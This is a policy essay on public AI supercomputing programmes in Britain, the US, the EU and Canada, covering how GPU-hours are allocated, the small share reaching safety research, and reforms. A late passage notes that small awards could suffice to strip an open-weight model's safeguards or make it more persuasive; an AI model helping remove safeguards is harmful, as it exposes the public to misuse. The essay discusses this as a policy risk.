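Public bodies, like companies, have not taken a consistent side on openness. In 2024 the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models. The British government funds open-source models at University College London, while UK AISI keeps its hacking tasks private. China promotes open weights but is preparing rules for the riskier ones.

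Public funders, unlike companies, require the papers they pay for to be free to read. This rule does not cover the findings that matter most for safety. The American testing centre could stop publishing its reports without breaking any funder's rule, just as Google could wait four months to confirm what Gemini had done.

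## Public computing power and who gets to use it

AI research depends on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and few universities own enough of them to train or closely study a large model. Governments therefore buy or rent chips and award researchers time on them, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). The awards seldom cover salaries, but they affect which experiments researchers can run, because one that needs 100,000 GPU-hours won't happen without an award.

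### How a project gets time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is the largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR). It cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, and served about 1,000 projects in its first year. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists it as having 5,448 Nvidia chips, so it can supply at most about 48 million GPU-hours a year.

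The choice of machine already favours some research. Training a large model takes thousands of closely linked chips, which Isambard-AI provides. Safety testers mostly run finished models, and rented cloud computing is often enough for that, but they need a secure place to run a model with its safeguards switched off. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised a mixture of supercomputers and cloud services, with "trusted environments" for UK AISI.

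Officials then decide who can apply and for what. The roadmap created one track for general use, one for scientific missions that the government chooses, and dedicated tracks for UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. The main call for proposals in 2026 offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The UK government's *AI open access call* lists six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety is not among them. An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, included defence and national security but also left out safety.

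A safety team could still apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms. But reviewers score how well each project fits a priority area, so a study of whether chatbots deceive their users is at a disadvantage compared with one on fusion reactors.

Researchers apply through an online portal. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and small firms up to 20,000, while the 2026 call offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million per project. The portal's designers want to cut the time from idea to access to "days to weeks" (Alam, 2026, *AIRRPortal*). Fast access especially helps safety research on open-weight models, because a warning about a new model is most useful soon after its release.

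Applicants in the 2026 call also had to review up to five other proposals each, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. If most applicants work on medicine or materials, so do most of the reviewers. The criteria reward ambition, novelty and previous use of GPUs, and a team that wants to repeat a company's safety test will struggle to show that its project is novel.

Officials sorted the reviewed proposals into three tiers and could use a partial lottery to choose among strong ones. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which now run the scheme together, made the final decisions. They can also pause a project to make room for an urgent national need. A pause would help if UK AISI had to test a dangerous new model at once, but it could interrupt another team's long safety experiment. BriCS, the university centre that operates the machine,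 cannot give anyone extra hours, according to its *Applying for Access*.

"Safer AI" is one of the AI Research Resource's official aims, according to BidStats' description of the evaluation contract, *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. In *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, Salmon (2026) reports that the evaluators counted 414 projects at 43 universities, and that about two-fifths of users credited the resource with new innovations, products or services. He reports no measure of whether AI had become safer.

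### Britain's plans for 2030

The UK government plans to expand its AI Research Resource (AIRR) from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, for more than £1 billion. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, and the "AI" figure counts less precise calculations that are good enough for many AI tasks. The government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a second machine, Zenith, at Cambridge.

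Capacity met demand during the period the evaluators studied, but they saw signs of strain as the Sovereign AI Unit began giving computing time to start-ups. Unless capacity grows as fast as the number of users, safety researchers will face more competition each year. Public machines also age quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026.

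### The American resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot run by the NSF. It combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits, datasets and trained models from companies and non-profits. Its partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. At launch, the NSF made safe, secure and trustworthy AI one of the pilot's first priorities, giving safety a higher formal priority than Britain's 2026 call did.

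The NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 projects and has over 25 private-sector partners. The NSF's announcement does not include the total computing capacity or a breakdown of the projects by subject.

In September 2026 the NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead a permanent operations centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a five-year award of $35 million, or $7 million a year, and a monthly cycle for allocating resources. A year earlier, Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported a plan to spend $35 million annually. The smaller figure is probably right because it comes from the award itself. The centre will run the portal, train users and coordinate the partners, so the award will add little computing power.

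Computing time is also of little use to researchers who have lost their funding. Kelley reported that the NSF began terminating many grants in April 2025 that officials considered too focused on diversity, including some for work on detecting deepfakes.

### Europe's AI Factories

The European Union runs its AI Factories through EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, national governments and industry that buys and shares supercomputers. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer with data, training and technical help, mainly for start-ups and small firms. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19 of them. The EU and its partners planned to spend about €10 billion on supercomputers and AI Factories between 2021 and 2027. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type.

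Companies apply through different routes, depending mainly on how much computing they need. Small requests get a quick answer, while those above 50,000 GPU-hours go to expert reviewers. These routes do not reserve a share for safety work, so safety start-ups compete with other AI companies. Scientists apply through separate calls. British researchers can use some of the machines because the UK belongs to EuroHPC.

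### Canada's late chips

Canada's first attempt at public AI computing fell behind the research it was meant to support. In 2021 the federal government set aside C$40 million for dedicated AI computing, with priority for AI researchers and the holders of its CIFAR chairs. The Digital Research Alliance was to arrange for three computing systems to be ready by mid-2023, but ISED found that some of the work slipped to as late as the first quarter of 2025.

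The request for information from suppliers was three months late, the calls for bids 12 to 15 months, the choice of systems 21 months and the preparation of data centres up to two years. Officials had to deal with many organisations and a shortage of equipment. They also had trouble agreeing how to divide the GPUs, and the allocation process finished 18 months late. The three AI institutes wanted the machines quickly, while the Alliance and ISED insisted on steps to make access fair across the country.

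Both sides had a reasonable case, but the delay coincided with the rise of large language models, when researchers needed more chips than anyone had expected in 2021. The government responded in its 2024 budget with C$2 billion for AI computing, 50 times the original sum. That December it allocated up to C$1 billion for public machines, C$700 million to encourage private data centres and C$300 million to help firms buy computing time. ISED's evaluation of the period to March 2025 found that federal money for new AI infrastructure had "yet to hit the ground".

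### How much time goes to safety

None of these four programmes has a published figure for the share of computing time that goes to safety research or model testing. Britain comes closest, because UK AISI has a guaranteed track and decides how to use it. The institute uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced systems, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). A 2024 presentation published by the STFC, a British research council, listed the institute among those entitled to time on the machine but gave no figure. The roadmap gives no percentage either, and the industry body techUK asked for more detail on the new allocation system.

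The guaranteed track means that safety work inside government does not have to compete with fusion or medicine for computing time. It helps university teams much less, because they would have to persuade UK AISI to share its hours or enter the general competition.

### What public machines are large enough to do

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about US$220 billion of capital spending for the year, or US$600 million a day. At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, Canada's C$2 billion is worth US$1.4 billion. Amazon spends that much in just under two and a half days, and spends Canada's original C$40 million in just over an hour. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and the company rents much of its computing power to customers, so the comparison overstates what it spends on its own AI research.

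A calculation of training time gives a better idea of what a public machine can do. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose each Isambard-AI chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum at the precision commonly used for training. The first two rows below use the sizes of Switzerland's Apertus models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The third uses the amount of training at which California's 2025 law begins to treat a model as a frontier model:

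| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Time using all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | 4 days |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | 33 days |
| California's frontier threshold | 10²⁶ | 69 million | About 17 months |

The largest award in Britain's 2026 call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is almost three times what the smallest run would need but only a third of what the middle one would. To reach the frontier threshold, the government would have to close the machine to all other users for well over a year, and the result would be out of date by the time it was finished.

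The planned expansion of the AIRR is unlikely to close the gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites evidence that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the cost would grow by a factor of 32 to about 525 over five years, while the AIRR is due to grow by a factor of 20. The paper concludes that most countries can realistically control how they run and use AI, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

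Much safety research can still run on public machines. Researchers can examine the internal activity of open-weight models, test how easily someone could remove their safeguards, and train many small models that differ in one respect to learn what causes a fault. Testing open-weight models is often cheap, as UK AISI's cyber tests showed. Public machines also suit slow comparisons that a company would interrupt to prepare a product.

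Alignment experiments on frontier models are still not feasible at this scale, and developers still control access to their closed models, however many chips the government buys.

### Three proposals for larger public resources

Supporters of NAIRR want Congress to establish it in law. According to MeriTalk, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026. The new operations centre makes the resource more stable, but a future administration could still end it by not renewing the award. A law would make that harder, though Congress would also have to provide the money. In 2023 a federal task force put the cost of a full-scale resource at $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, more than 60 times the operations centre's annual budget.

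California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI creates a group to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027, but this provision takes effect only if the legislature funds the work. The law commits the cluster to AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", which gives safety researchers a stronger claim to computing time than a list of scientific fields does. But those terms could cover almost any project, so the share of computing time that goes to safety research would depend on the allocation rules.

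A European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, would be much more ambitious. CERN's member states jointly pay for machines that none would build alone. In February 2025 the European Commission compared its planned AI gigafactories to CERN and proposed a €20 billion fund for them. Each would be a public-private site with about 100,000 advanced chips, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Even with chips no faster than Isambard-AI's, one gigafactory could do enough computation to reach California's frontier threshold in about a month.

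Pooling money makes sense given the costs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a similar partnership led by the United States, put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million, and the cluster to run it at about ten times as much. It warned that if past trends continued, a single run could cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Even a wealthy group of countries might then afford only one project at a time, and they would have to agree on what it should be. That could be slow, since Canada needed an extra 18 months to settle how to share GPUs domestically.

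A more serious weakness in the comparison with CERN is that CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. That is safe for particle physics, but a laboratory that trained a model capable of breaking into well-protected networks should not publish the weights. It would need secrecy rules and protection against theft, and its member states would argue about who could use the model. A laboratory that worked only on testing and alignment would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need frontier models to study.

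### Who benefits from public compute

The case for these schemes is that they let people outside rich companies and universities work on AI. Technopolis, a consultancy, studied demand for computing on behalf of the British government and found that national machines supplied just under a third of the computing that academics used, according to Salmon. Its survey probably over-represented people who already use those machines. A separate report for the government estimated that British public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1.

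These findings don't show how much of the research would have happened anyway. Britain's partial lottery offers a better test, because researchers can compare what teams with similar proposals publish in the years after some win the draw and others lose. A consistent difference would be good evidence of what the computing time achieved.

Critics object that the money goes largely to chip and cloud companies. Nvidia made the chips in Isambard-AI, and NAIRR relies on companies that gain future customers when researchers learn to use their products. Britain openly uses public computing as industrial policy. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, it announced another national AI supercomputer in June 2026. The machine is due in 2030, and £400 million of its £750 million cost is for specialised chips. The government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* lists procurement as one of four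 ways to support British chip firms.

Governments have to pay some supplier for every public computer, so the objection is strongest when a supplier's interests determine what researchers can do. Free credits that work on only one company's cloud are worse in this respect than a machine that runs standard software. In its roadmap, the British government promises a range of suppliers and systems that let users move their work between machines. Both would reduce the problem if the government keeps its promises.

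The other objection is that public compute may speed up the development of risky abilities. In April 2026 the Sovereign AI Unit gave the London start-up Cosine 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model, and got an option to invest in the company's next funding round (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). A better coding model may also be better at hacking. Other start-ups can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI.

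Awards of this size are far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, so they do little to speed up the AI race. A greater danger is that someone uses one to remove an open-weight model's safeguards or train it to be more persuasive. Either takes a tiny fraction of the effort of building the model, and even a beginner's award of 10,000 GPU-hours could be enough.

### Rules that could favour safety

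Reserving a share of public computing time is the simplest way to protect safety research. Setting aside 5% of Isambard-AI for safety researchers outside government would provide about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 24 projects of 100,000 hours each. But applicants would then have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research, which has no agreed definition. UKRI would have to publish its own definition and use reviewers who know the field, rather than rival applicants from other subjects.

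The government could also screen risky projects before awarding computing time. Before Isambard-AI was complete, PoliticsHome reported that UK AISI would help approve projects and be able to examine code on the machine, though the details were undecided. Checking every project would slow the scheme down considerably, so it would be more sensible to check only those that train models in fields such as hacking or biology, or that use a very large number of computing hours.

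The government could set stricter publication conditions for public compute than for ordinary grants, because it can refuse more computing time to a team that breaks them. It could require researchers to publish their methods and failures within a year, unless UK AISI agreed that the details were dangerous. If a company wanted to keep its model private, the government could instead require it to let UK AISI test the model before release. UK AISI would then have a contractual right to test at least some British models, which is a stronger position than it has with American companies.

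Governments could start by publishing how many computing hours each subject receives, which would show whether "safer AI" receives any. This would take little extra work, because the AIRR's portal already tracks the use of awards.
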